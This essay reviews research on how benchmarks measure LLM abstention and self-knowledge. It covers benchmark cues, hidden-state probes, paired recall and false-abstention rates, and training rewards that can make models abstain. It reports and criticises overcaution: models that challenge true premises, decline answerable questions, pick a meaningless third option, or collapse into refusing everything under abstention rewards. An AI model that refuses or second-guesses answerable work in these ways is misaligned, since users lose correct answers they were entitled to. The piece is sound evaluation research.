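On SelfAware, probes of the models' hidden states almost perfectly separate questions that have answers from those that don't. A word counter achieves most of that separation without any model, and a hidden state reflects the words the model has just read, so the probes may be picking up wording rather than the models' knowledge of which questions have answers. On CREPE, where the words help much less, the probes' score falls to about 0.7. Wagner concludes that most of the separation on SelfAware is specific to that benchmark.

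Probes trained on one set of questions do seem to work to some extent on others. Probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, nearly as well as probes trained on CREPE itself. Wagner also wrote simple factual questions about well-known and invented countries for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. The SelfAware probe scored 0.76 on these, and a probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. The unanswerable questions in SelfAware and the country set share no vocabulary, so the models probably represent something about answerability beyond the wording, though the signal is modest.

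Even on CREPE, a stronger classifier can do better than 0.59 from the questions alone. Yu and colleagues trained one based on the language model RoBERTa, and it reached a macro-F1 (a score averaged over the two labels) of 66.9, against 42.9 for always answering "no false premise". They attributed this to bias in the questions. But RoBERTa had already been trained on a great deal of text, so it may have used knowledge from that text to identify some of the false assumptions. Neither this result nor a probe score of 0.7 can distinguish between those explanations.

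Wagner's main finding is about what such benchmarks measure even when they contain no cues. Wagner sorted the SelfAware questions into those a model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly, and the unanswerable ones. For Gemma 2 2B, average confidence on a standardized scale was 0.77 for the correct answers, −0.23 for the wrong ones and −0.05 for the unanswerable questions. The probe's averages were 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90. So confidence hardly separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions, which the probe separated clearly, but it did separate right answers from wrong ones, which the probe hardly did. The larger models showed much the same pattern. Even when Wagner trained the probe without the wrongly answered questions, it still grouped them with the correctly answered ones.

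A model could therefore be good at declining unanswerable questions but poor at noticing its own mistakes. Wagner suggests answering only when both signals are high. With Llama 3.1 8B, this rule let through 12 of the 16 test questions that the model would get right, while a threshold on confidence alone let through 5. Both rules met the same limits on wrong answers and on answers to unanswerable questions, but 16 questions is a very small sample.

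The models made little use of the information that the probes found. Wagner gave Llama 3.1 8B 120 sound questions from CREPE and 120 with false premises. When told simply to answer, it challenged none of the false premises. When told to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. Qwen2.5 7B did worse, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions. A test with only false premises would have shown a large improvement in both models.

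Wagner then let the probe choose which 35% of the questions came with the instruction. Llama now challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. If both kinds are equally common, the share of its challenges that were deserved rose from 56% to 75%. (Wagner describes this as roughly tripling precision, which these rates don't support.)

### Cues in the answers

Some tests ask a model to choose between a true answer and a false one. These measure truthfulness or error detection rather than metacognition itself, but spotting a false answer is close to what a model must do when it monitors itself. Namjoo and colleagues audited 14 datasets, most of which use this format or a similar one. They began with TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Its current two-choice version has 790 pairs of answers.

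They reduced each answer to six numbers: whether it opens with a negation, how many negation words it contains, how often it hedges with words like "probably", how many words it has, how long those words are on average, and how many of them are distinct. A simple classifier then labelled each answer as true or false from these numbers alone, without the text of the question or the answer. It got 68.9% right, with an AUC (another name for AUROC) of 0.715.

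Most of this came from negation. The word "no" appears in 195 of the true answers and 49 of the false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC fell to 0.592.

HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with hallucinated ones, had a much stronger cue. The hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, and the six features reached an AUC of 0.973. Without the features related to length, the AUC was 0.544. Other benchmarks can inherit this flaw. Namjoo and colleagues report that HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA, and that the same features reach an AUC of 0.971 on those items. Some benchmarks avoid large cues, such as PIQA, a test of practical common sense, where the AUC was only 0.509.

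### When "not enough information" means a blank page

Fact-checking benchmarks can have a similar flaw in the evidence. A model reads a claim and some evidence, then labels the claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information". Items with the last label need evidence that doesn't settle the claim, and it is easier to insert a fixed placeholder or an unrelated passage than to find evidence that is relevant but inconclusive.

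Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested whether this choice matters. They trained the same model on several versions of a scientific dataset, changing only the evidence in the "not enough information" items. The model trained with placeholders got a perfect score for that label on new placeholder items, but scored zero on items with relevant but inconclusive evidence. It also recognized none of 54 difficult items that human annotators had confirmed as inconclusive, giving the correct label an average probability of 0.013.

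Training on unrelated passages worked only slightly better, with the model recognizing 21.6% of the 54 items. A model trained on near misses recognized 69.1%. Qiu and colleagues found these near misses by searching for text that shared many words with the claim.

A general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, handled the difficult items well before any extra training but failed on them in every run after fine-tuning on placeholders. Training on the easy cue took away an ability the model already had, and its score on placeholder items did not show the loss.

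### When a cue is real evidence

Not every cue is a flaw. Namjoo and colleagues concede that negation often belongs in TruthfulQA's true answers, because the questions are about myths and the right response to a myth is usually to deny it. Someone who knew a quiz was about myths would sensibly lean toward "no". More generally, a forecaster who wants accurate probabilities should use any clue that improves them.

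Some clues in a question's wording also work outside the test. Asai and Choi found such clues in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Their classifier, which saw only the question, got 72.7% of the labels right, compared with 58.9% for always guessing the most common label. They looked at 50 cases that both this classifier and a full question-answering model had got right. About a third were too vague or weren't real questions, and 13% contained telltale phrases such as "which of the following". A search that asks which of the following is true, with no list attached, is unanswerable wherever it appears, so a model is right to decline it.

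The word "never" doesn't in itself make a question unanswerable. Its link to unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 reflects how one group of paid workers wrote, and a model's users won't necessarily write the same way.

Negation in TruthfulQA is a harder case because denials are more often true when the subject is a myth, but not when it is a surprising fact. Bananas, for example, are slightly radioactive. A model that had learned to deny anything odd would get this wrong and still do well on TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues also collected 131 pairs of answers to neutral factual questions, written by a language model instructed to ignore style. The six-feature classifier trained on TruthfulQA chose the true answer in 59.5% of the pairs, so the cue seems to carry little information on ordinary subjects. One fair repair would be to keep the denials and add questions whose true answers are surprising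 and affirmative.

### Did any model use the cue?

A partial-input test shows that a cue is available, but not that any particular model relied on it. In Wagner's results on SelfAware, the wording predicted answerability at 0.87, but the models' confidence in their answers predicted it at only 0.54 to 0.67, even after Wagner trained a classifier to get the most out of those confidence scores. So their confidence mostly didn't follow the wording. Gemma 2 2B reached 0.88 when asked directly whether it could answer, but it could have used either the wording or real judgment.

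To show that a model uses a cue, a researcher has to change the cue and see whether the model's behavior changes. Sen and Saffari did this by adding negation to every test question. Models trained on the other four datasets mostly ignored it, and their scores against the original answers stayed at 48% to 94% of the usual level. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 gave the original answer less than 3% of the time. Sen and Saffari suspect that it had learned to treat negated questions as unanswerable. That is plausible but unproven, since a model that understood negation would also have stopped giving the original answer. Testing it on negated questions that the passage does answer would show which explanation is right.

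Namjoo and colleagues have better evidence. They had a language model write 131 pairs of answers with the usual style reversed. The false answers opened with a negation, contained a hedge and ran longer, while the true ones were short positive statements. For example, the false answer about juice cleanses begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". For each of nine language and text-embedding models, they then trained a classifier on the model's internal representations of TruthfulQA answers.

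The classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B chose the true answer in 26.7% of the reversed pairs. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so it was probably following the style. Training it on a version of TruthfulQA with less of the cue raised its score to 45.0%, while training it on a random subset of the same size gave 24.2%. Five of the nine classifiers improved by a statistically significant amount. This is good evidence that classifiers trained on TruthfulQA can learn to rely on the cue, but it doesn't show that a chatbot uses negation when it takes the test.

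The experiments by Qiu and colleagues are the most convincing, because Qiu and colleagues varied the cue in the training data, kept the claims and labels comparable, and measured the effect. But in all three studies the models had trained on data that contained the cue, so none of the studies shows that a general-purpose chatbot picks up a benchmark's cues without such training. The risk is greater once developers train on the benchmark or on data built in the same way.

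### Natural questions, pruning and matched pairs

Collecting natural questions avoids the habits of people who are paid to write unanswerable ones, but it doesn't remove every cue, as Natural Questions shows, and it makes the labels less certain. Yu and colleagues labeled CREPE using the most popular Reddit reply to each question. People who saw that reply reached a macro-F1 of 85.1, while people who could search the web but didn't see it reached only 70.9, not much better than the question-only classifier's 66.9. Yu and colleagues examined 44 of the web searchers' errors and attributed 43% to genuine disagreement over what the question meant or whether the false assumption mattered, and another 11% to wrong labels. So a model with excellent judgment might not score much higher on CREPE than one that relies on style.

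Pruning keeps an existing benchmark and removes the items that contribute most to a cue. Namjoo and colleagues applied it to the 790 pairs in TruthfulQA as follows:

1. They fit the six-feature classifier to all the pairs. This gives each feature a weight, which is large if the classifier relies on it heavily.
2. They find the direction of each feature's overall gap. For example, true answers contain more negation words than false ones.
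3. They score every pair. If a pair's own gap on a feature points the same way as the overall gap, they multiply its size (in standard deviations) by the size of the feature's weight and add the result to the score. If it points the other way, that feature adds nothing.
4. They remove the pair with the highest score, refit the classifier and recalculate the gaps.
5. They repeat this until the classifier's AUC, measured on pairs held out from its training, is no higher than 0.53.
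6. They go back through the removed pairs and restore any whose return keeps the AUC at or below 0.53, until they can restore no more.

If the true answer in a pair begins "No" and the false one contains no negation, the pair strengthens the overall pattern, so it gets a high score and is likely to be removed early. A pair with the negation in its false answer scores zero for that feature. The procedure removed 403 pairs and then restored 89, leaving 476. On these, using the six features to tell true answers from false ones gives an AUC of 0.528 and labels 52.2% of the answers correctly.

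Refitting after each removal matters. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and removed them in order of score, the AUC never fell below 0.58.

The low final AUC may overstate how well pruning removed the cues, because the same six features were used both to prune the benchmark and to test the result. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that other features may reveal more cues. Pruning also changed what the benchmark covers, keeping 78 of the 100 pairs in the general "misconceptions" category but only 1 of 10 on politics and 3 of 16 on nutrition. The rankings of 14 models on the pruned and full sets had a correlation of 0.915, slightly lower than the average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size.

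Matched pairs keep the wording of a question from giving away whether it has an answer. The test writer starts with a question and a passage that answers it, then makes a second version by deleting a fact needed for the answer. For example, a passage says that a train left at 9:00 and traveled 120 kilometers at 60 kilometers an hour, and the question is when it arrived. The answer is 11:00, but if the writer deletes the speed, the question can't be answered. Because the question is the same in both versions, a classifier that sees only the question can do no better than 50%. A model gets credit for the pair only if it answers the complete version correctly and declines to answer the incomplete one. A model that always declines gets no credit, and one that decides at random, with even odds, whether to answer gets credit for at most a quarter of the pairs on average. Qiu and colleagues used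 a similar method as an extra check, removing a necessary fact from the evidence for claims that depend on several facts.

Deleting a fact from a question can itself give away that the question has no answer. The incomplete train problem is shorter and contains one number fewer than the complete version, so a model could learn to decline problems with too few numbers. The writer can counter this by also deleting an irrelevant number from the complete version. The remaining text may still settle the question, so someone has to check it. When annotators reviewed 250 of Qiu and colleagues' near misses and similar items, they rejected 10.8% because the evidence did settle the claim or because the item was ambiguous or invalid. A model may also remember the missing fact if it is public knowledge.

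Wagner kept each question the same and changed only the name in it, asking about the capitals, languages and currencies of familiar countries and of obscure ones such as Nauru and Comoros. The probes separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.80 or more, while the models' output confidence stayed between 0.42 and 0.55. But these questions do have answers. Wagner labeled the obscure countries as unknown in advance, based on their prominence, and counted any answer about them as an error, so a model that correctly named the capital of Comoros would lose credit. Deleting a fact avoids this problem, but it tests only whether a model notices missing information. A model that passes may still be unable to tell which of its own answers are wrong.

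## Do these tests separate good judgment from general suspicion?

If every question in a test is unanswerable, a model can get a perfect score by declining everything. A model can also score well because the scoring software can't read its output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which models could call software functions, but no function applied to some of the requests, so the correct response was to call none. One model scored 97.5% on those requests, ahead of 91.5% for the best of the three other models. The scoring software couldn't read the format of this model's function calls, so it counted them as correct decisions not to call a function. The same model scored 10.5% on a measure of whether models called functions correctly.

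A suspicious model benefits in the same way. In Wagner's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B challenged 57% of the sound questions after being told to look for false assumptions. It would lose no points for this on a test where every question has a false premise. A fair test therefore needs control questions that are answerable, similar to the others in subject and style, and scored so that the model loses points for declining to answer.

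### Two rates instead of one

Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. The false abstention rate, which some papers call over-abstention, is the share of answerable questions that it declines. Suppose two models each take a test with 100 questions of each kind:

| | Suspicious model declines | Suspicious model answers | Discerning model declines | Discerning model answers |
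|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unanswerable questions | 90 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| 100 answerable questions | 60 | 40 | 10 | 90 |

On the unanswerable questions alone, the suspicious model scores higher because it declines 90 of them, while the discerning model declines 70. But the suspicious model also declines 60 of the answerable questions, compared with 10 for the discerning model. The gap between the rates at which a model declines unanswerable and answerable questions is therefore 30 points for the suspicious model and 60 for the discerning one. A model that declines everything has a gap of zero, and a model that declines at random has an average gap of zero.

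Many papers instead report precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted. Here it is 60% for the suspicious model (90 of 150) and 87.5% for the discerning one (70 of 80). But precision depends on the mix of questions. With 900 unanswerable questions and 100 answerable ones, the suspicious model's precision would rise to 93%, even though it would still decline 60% of the answerable questions.

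A "false" abstention can show good metacognition, because a model should decline an answerable question if it doesn't know the answer. To tell caution from needless suspicion, a researcher also has to find out whether the model would have answered correctly.

### What AbstentionBench measures

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, first released in June 2025) tested 20 models on a combined set of 20 datasets. The questions cover unsolved problems, false premises, missing details, unclear requests, matters of opinion and facts that have changed since the model's training. For math and science, the researchers took ordinary problems and added a copy of each with everything before the final question deleted.

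AbstentionBench labels each question by whether a model should abstain, so it does contain controls. Declining an answerable question lowers a model's precision, and answering it counts toward accuracy if a reference answer exists. But the headline score is recall, which Kirichenko and colleagues chose because precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets. They took this to mean that models rarely abstain too much. That is probably right for many of the datasets, but a false abstention rate would have shown it more directly.

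The grading also makes the scores somewhat uncertain. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, decides whether each response is an abstention, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. Its prompt includes the label for whether abstention was appropriate, with a warning not to rely on it much. If the grader relied on the label anyway, it would tend to count a vague reply as an abstention when abstaining was right and as an answer when answering was right, which would inflate both recall and precision.

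The best-known result concerns reasoning fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from:

| | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
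| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Kirichenko and colleagues describe this as an average fall of 24%. That figure is in percentage points, because it averages the falls of 20 and 28 points in the table. The relative fall is about a third.

Recall, the share of unanswerable questions a model declines, can't show whether the reasoning models became worse at recognizing these questions or just more willing to answer. Suppose Llama 3.3 70B declines 66% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. In signal detection theory, a model with the same ability to tell them apart (a d' of about 2.1) but more willingness to answer could decline 46% and 1.5%. Recall would fall by 20 points, while the false abstention rate would fall by only 3.5 points, which is easy to overlook.

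Some of the evidence in AbstentionBench suggests that models fail to abstain because they are too bold. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while working through a problem but gave a definite answer anyway. A system prompt describing when to abstain also raised recall in both reasoning and ordinary models without significantly reducing precision. Kirichenko and colleagues still attribute the failures to a basic inability to reason about uncertainty, and say that a prompt is unlikely to fix it. Both explanations may be partly true, but either way, users of the reasoning models get more confident answers to unanswerable questions.

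### Later models

Researchers have since run newer models on at least parts of AbstentionBench. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, reports precision, recall and accuracy on it. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench BBQ*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists TIAR alongside three commercial models from 2025. BBQ asks about people in situations that invite stereotypes, sometimes without enough information to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a recall of 100% but a precision of 78.5%, so more than a fifth of its abstentions were on answerable questions. Gemini 3 has a recall of 96.1% and a precision of 98%, which looks like better judgment.

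The models' ranking changes with the type of question. On questions whose answers have changed, Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* lists a recall of 73.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.6% for Gemini 3. The percentages on both pages are consistent with samples of 50 to 60 unanswerable questions per dataset, so small differences mean little.

Later work also supports the finding about reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models tended to do worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions of those models did better at abstaining overall. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests instructions for robots, GPT 5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings.

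The clearest recent evidence on suspicion comes from outside AbstentionBench. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models, some released within weeks of the study, multiple-choice questions on Arctic science. Each model saw versions that included the correct answer and versions that replaced it with a wrong one. OpenAI's Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions when the correct answer was there, and its abstention rate rose by 11.1 percentage points when it wasn't. That gives it a recall of about 74%, but most of this reflects a general readiness to abstain. At the other extreme, GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained when the correct answer was present. Across the eight models, removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average.

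Astra may have declined many of the answerable questions because it didn't know enough about the Arctic, which would be good judgment. A model that doesn't know the answer also can't tell that the answer is missing, so the small rise is weak evidence against Astra's self-knowledge.

### Adding "Unknown" to the choices

Some tests list "Unknown" or "I don't know" among the possible answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects models' responses to questions that do have answers. The current version tests three 2026 models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The models read a set of premises and decided whether a conclusion was true or false. All 1,000 conclusions were one or the other.

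When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, from about 79% to 60%. GPT-5.4-nano was the most extreme case. On one of the two datasets, it got 61.9% right without the option and chose "Unknown" 69.4% of the time when it was available.

When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose those words nearly as often, with the rate changing by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues argue that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention. But a model that was already unsure may have taken the odd third option as the way to express doubt. The substitution shows that models will choose the third option without the word "Unknown", but it doesn't rule out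 that they are unsure when they do.

A rerun helps to separate good judgment from general suspicion. Ling and colleagues took the questions on which the models had abstained, removed the extra option and asked again. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. If they either fully knew each answer or guessed blindly, they knew about 32% of the answers. But they would also get 66% right if they had a modest hunch about every question. Abstaining would then make sense if the penalty for a mistake were at least about twice the reward for a correct answer, and the prompt didn't state a penalty. So the rerun shows that the models had useful information about many of the questions they abstained on, but not that they were sure of the answers.

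The models explained their abstentions poorly, though. All of these problems had answers, but when asked whether they had abstained because they couldn't solve the problem or because it had no answer, the models said it had no answer at least 94.6% of the time.

Ling and colleagues also tested the models on 600 conclusions that the premises left open, and the models correctly chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of them. They also chose it for 34.5% of the questions that could be answered, so their choice depended at least partly on whether the premises settled the question. A benchmark made only of unanswerable items would not detect those wrong abstentions. At these rates, if one question in ten were unanswerable, only about 22% of the models' "Unknown" answers would be correct.

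The effect nearly disappeared on ordinary four-option questions, where adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. So a model can look cautious on one benchmark and bold on another because of the format and the kind of problem. Developers of benchmarks that offer an "Unknown" option should also run the answerable questions without it and publish both accuracies. *Abstain-R1* (2026) instead removes "I don't know" from the choices in an existing benchmark, arguing that listing it gives every question a formally correct answer. The model then has to express doubt without being offered the option, which is closer to ordinary use but may also penalize a model for obeying an instruction to pick from the list.

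### Checking every assumption

Trying to make a model more careful can also make it suspicious. A common way to catch false-premise questions is to have the model list a question's assumptions, check each one, and then reply.

In *Don't "Well, Actually" Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (August 2026), Wang, Shwartz and Gonen compared such methods with simply asking the question, on four benchmarks and models from several families. They scored replies on whether they corrected false premises and left the premises of ordinary questions alone. Methods that did better on false premises almost always did worse on ordinary questions, because they "corrected" things that were true.

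Checking presuppositions was the weak step. The researchers gave them to models directly and asked whether each was true. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 of 100 false presuppositions, but it also rejected 78 of 116 true ones. OLMo 3 7B rejected all 100 false ones and 96 of the 116 true ones, so a test with only false premises would have given it a perfect score. With reasoning turned on, Gemini rejected 91 of the true presuppositions, up from 78, so reasoning doesn't always make a model bolder. Gemini did better on simpler facts taken from a database, accepting about three quarters of the true ones, with or without web search.

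To estimate the effect on real use, Wang and colleagues labeled 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and found that about 13% had a false premise. At that rate, plain answering gave the best overall score. To break even with it, a method that checks premises has to gain almost seven points on false-premise questions for each point it loses on ordinary ones (0.87 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 6.7). With a sample of only 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. The calculation also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A patient who acts on a false belief about cancer may suffer far more than one who reads an unnecessary correction, so a medical service might reasonably accept a more suspicious method than the one that scores best here.

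### Missing facts and usable falsehoods

Most unanswerable questions in these benchmarks are missing a fact, but in real use the problem is often that someone has supplied a wrong one. Madiraju (October 2026) found in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* that models detect missing facts more readily than wrong ones.

Madiraju added invented premises to the questions in math word problems. Some premises were useless for the calculation. For example, one question stated that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, though the problem contained no prices. The model correctly replied that it couldn't tell. Another version stated that Jones sold each item for $3, which the problem didn't support either, and the model multiplied and answered $42. Four small and medium-sized open models flagged 8 to 30 percentage points fewer questions as unanswerable when the invented premise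 was usable in the calculation.

Madiraju acknowledges that this doesn't prove bad judgment. The premises were unsupported rather than false, and nobody told the models to reject them. If a person says "given that each costs $3", replying with the total is cooperative.

A smaller experiment avoids this objection. Madiraju gave Gemma-4-E2B a partly worked solution and either deleted an intermediate number or replaced it with a wrong one, which the model could have checked against the problem. When the change came late in the solution, the model recovered the right answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion and 34.5% after a corruption. It flagged only 34% of the corrupted numbers. This is one small model, but the result suggests that a model could do well on the matched pairs made by deleting a fact by checking only whether it has enough to calculate with.

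Asking the same model for more scrutiny made it less useful without improving its judgment. When Madiraju had it label each question as one to answer, query or reject before replying, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

### Recognizing a bad question and answering it anyway

A model with low abstention recall may still have recognized the bad questions. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (August 2026), Du and Hu studied math and code questions that break a formal rule, such as asking for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Before a model wrote anything, its hidden state's position along a single direction separated these questions from matched valid ones, with an average AUC of 0.939 across 11 models. Yet the models often gave the impossible questions an ordinary-looking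 answer.

Du and Hu compared this direction with the one associated with refusing harmful requests and found an average cosine of 0.087, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. So training a model to refuse dangerous requests probably does little to make it decline impossible ones. In metacognitive terms, the models had a signal that could serve monitoring, but they didn't use it for control.

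Shifting the hidden state along the direction changed the models' behavior, which is better evidence than a probe alone. But with the strongest push toward "impossible", Mistral 7B also treated as invalid about 35% of the valid code questions it had previously handled normally. Amplifying the signal on every question produces suspicion, whereas good judgment would require the model to act on the signal only when it is high. Du and Hu make claims only about formal impossibility, not false premises or missing evidence.

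### Reporting both rates

Ravikumar recommends breaking abstention rates down by type of problem, and the most important division is between answerable and unanswerable questions. Sinha and McDonald (2026) made this division for 13 models in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*. Physicians wrote the questions without seeing the reports, so a quarter of the questions had no answer in them. The usual score, F1, gives credit both for correct abstentions and for words that match the reference answer.

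The table shows four of the models. The last column applies the d' formula to the two abstention rates.

| | F1 | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.717 | 88.3% | 12.8% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.714 | 83.8% | 5.7% | 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.710 | 77.3% | 6.1% | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.676 | 74.0% | 13.0% | 1.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has much higher recall than Llama 4 Maverick, but it also declines twice as many answerable questions. Their d' values are about the same, so Sonnet seems more cautious rather than better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. DeepSeek V3.2 does worse than Sonnet on unanswerable questions and no better on answerable ones, so more caution wouldn't close the gap. Opus 5's lead over Sonnet could be chance, since there are only 154 unanswerable questions.

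The same two rates show whether an intervention improves judgment. When Sinha and McDonald added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt, 12 of the 13 models declined more of the answerable questions. F1 barely changed, but in total the models gave 55 fewer false answers and withdrew 272 answers to answerable questions, about three quarters of which had matched the reference answer fairly well.

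Benchmark designers should report abstention recall alongside the false abstention rate, using closely matched sound and flawed questions. Some of the flawed questions should contain a false claim that the model could use in an answer. Designers should also make the model answer the sound questions it declined, to see how many it would have got right. Reporting both rates under a neutral prompt and a cautious one would show how much a model's recall depends on its general willingness to answer. This comparison matters most for models that developers have rewarded for abstaining, since their recall can rise just because they decline more often.

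## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for abstaining?

A developer who wants a model to abstain more often can use a test's scoring rule as the training reward, giving 1 point for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". The best policy is then to answer only when the chance of being right is above Chow's threshold, λ/(1 + λ).

Reinforcement learning samples responses from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights slightly so that higher-scoring responses become more likely. After many such steps, the model may have learned to recognize the questions it gets wrong, or it may have learned the much cruder lesson that abstaining is safe.

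### TruthRL and a penalty of one

TruthRL, a method that Wei, Yang and colleagues published in 2025, uses this reward with λ = 1, so abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when the chance of being right is below 50%. It trains the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, often eight, and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward to get that response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

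*TIAR* credits TruthRL with reducing hallucination rates by 19.1%. It also uses TruthRL as a baseline, retraining two open models with 8 billion parameters each and testing them on AbstentionBench. Another baseline, R-Tuning, is an older method that trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it never got right in 256 attempts. With Llama 3.1, TruthRL beat R-Tuning on five of the six datasets shown, both on accuracy and on F1 for abstention, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. On FreshQA, for example, TruthRL had an F1 of 74.7 and an accuracy of 54%, compared with 69.9 and 40% for R-Tuning. With Qwen3, TruthRL had the higher F1 on only two of the six. The comparison doesn't include the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much either method changed them.

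The TruthRL models didn't learn to decline everything. On math problems, some of which lacked necessary information, 99.2% of Llama's abstentions were warranted, and it declined 65.5% of the problems it should have declined.

### How a model can stop answering altogether

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the same kind of reward can lead a model to decline nearly everything, including questions it can answer. In one simulation, half the questions are easy and half are hard. The model has a 90% chance of being right on the easy ones and 20% on the hard ones. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold for answering is 82%, so the model should answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones.

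| Policy | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1.475 |
| Answer easy, decline hard | 0.225 |
| Decline everything | 0 |

The model starts out answering nearly everything. The collapse then happens as follows:

1. The hard questions lose an average of 3.4 points each when the model answers them, while the easy ones gain only 0.45. Answering less often across the board therefore raises the average reward.
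2. Training doesn't set a separate abstention rate for each question. It changes weights that affect many questions at once, so pressure from the hard questions also makes the model decline the easy ones.
3. As the model answers less, the reward for answering has less influence. If the model answers with probability p, the size of the push on that decision (the reward gradient) is proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is about 0.11 when the model answers 88% of the time, but 0.0001 when it answers one time in 10,000. The model rarely tries the easy questions any more, so it rarely collects the reward that would bring it back.
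4. The usual safeguard weakens for the same reason. Developers often penalize a model for moving away from its original behavior, as measured by the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. The pull back toward the original model is also multiplied by p(1 − p). For a model that originally answered 88% of the time, the pull is about 450 times weaker at one answer in 10,000 than at one in two.
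5. The average reward rises from a negative number toward zero, quickly at first and then more slowly. On a graph of the training run this looks like steady improvement, although the model is giving up points it could have earned on the easy questions.

The safeguard is also too weak to rule out total abstention. For the model that began by answering 88% of the time, the KL divergence from never answering is only about 2.1. Developers typically multiply the divergence by a coefficient between 0.001 and 0.05, so the penalty is at most 0.11 points, while declining every question gains about 1.3 points in this example. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would help, because it would then grow without limit as the chance of answering approaches zero, but developers don't normally do this.

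According to Che and colleagues, the collapse requires three conditions in the kind of model they analyze: answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a limited mechanism for deciding whether to answer, and abstaining is one of the actions that training rewards. If training could adjust the decision for each question separately, the model would come close to following Chow's rule. A smaller penalty also prevents the collapse in the example. With λ = 1, answering everything earns 0.1 points on average, so there is no general pressure to abstain.

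The first condition isn't unusual. As Che and colleagues point out, nearly every leading model scored below zero on AA-Omniscience, which also uses a penalty of one. Training one of these models on similar questions with the benchmark's scoring rule could therefore initially push it toward abstaining on everything.

### How GRPO can erase the penalty

Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. This keeps update sizes stable, but it can also undo the penalty the developer chose.

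Suppose a model abstains in seven of eight sampled responses to a question, earning zero for each, and answers in the eighth. If the answer is right, it earns 1, the group's average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the answer's advantage is 0.875 ÷ 0.331, or 2.65. If the answer is wrong and the penalty λ is 4.5, the average is −0.5625 and the standard deviation is 1.488, so the advantage is −3.9375 ÷ 1.488, or −2.65. Any other penalty would also give −2.65, because λ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. The model therefore trains as though λ were 1.

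If the model has a 70% chance of getting a question right, answering loses 0.65 points on average under the intended rule, so the model should decline. After normalization, the average advantage of answering is 0.7 × 2.65 − 0.3 × 2.65 = 1.06, so training pushes the model to answer. Normalization has lowered the effective threshold for answering from 82% to 50%.

This happens only when answers are rare within a group. When they are common, training pushes the model to decline the same question. The two pressures balance at an answer rate that falls as the group grows. So on questions with a 50% to 82% chance of success, how often the model abstains may depend more on group size, a setting of the training algorithm, than on what the model knows. Che and colleagues confirmed the main prediction in a limited experiment that trained only a small decision component on top of a real model. When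 answers were rare, the push was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

Some versions of the algorithm leave out the division, which restores the intended penalty, but they don't prevent the collapse because the factor p(1 − p) remains. Discarding groups in which every response earned the same reward doesn't prevent it either. This avoids updates that would have had no effect, but the model still needs as many samples as before to find the rewarding answers.

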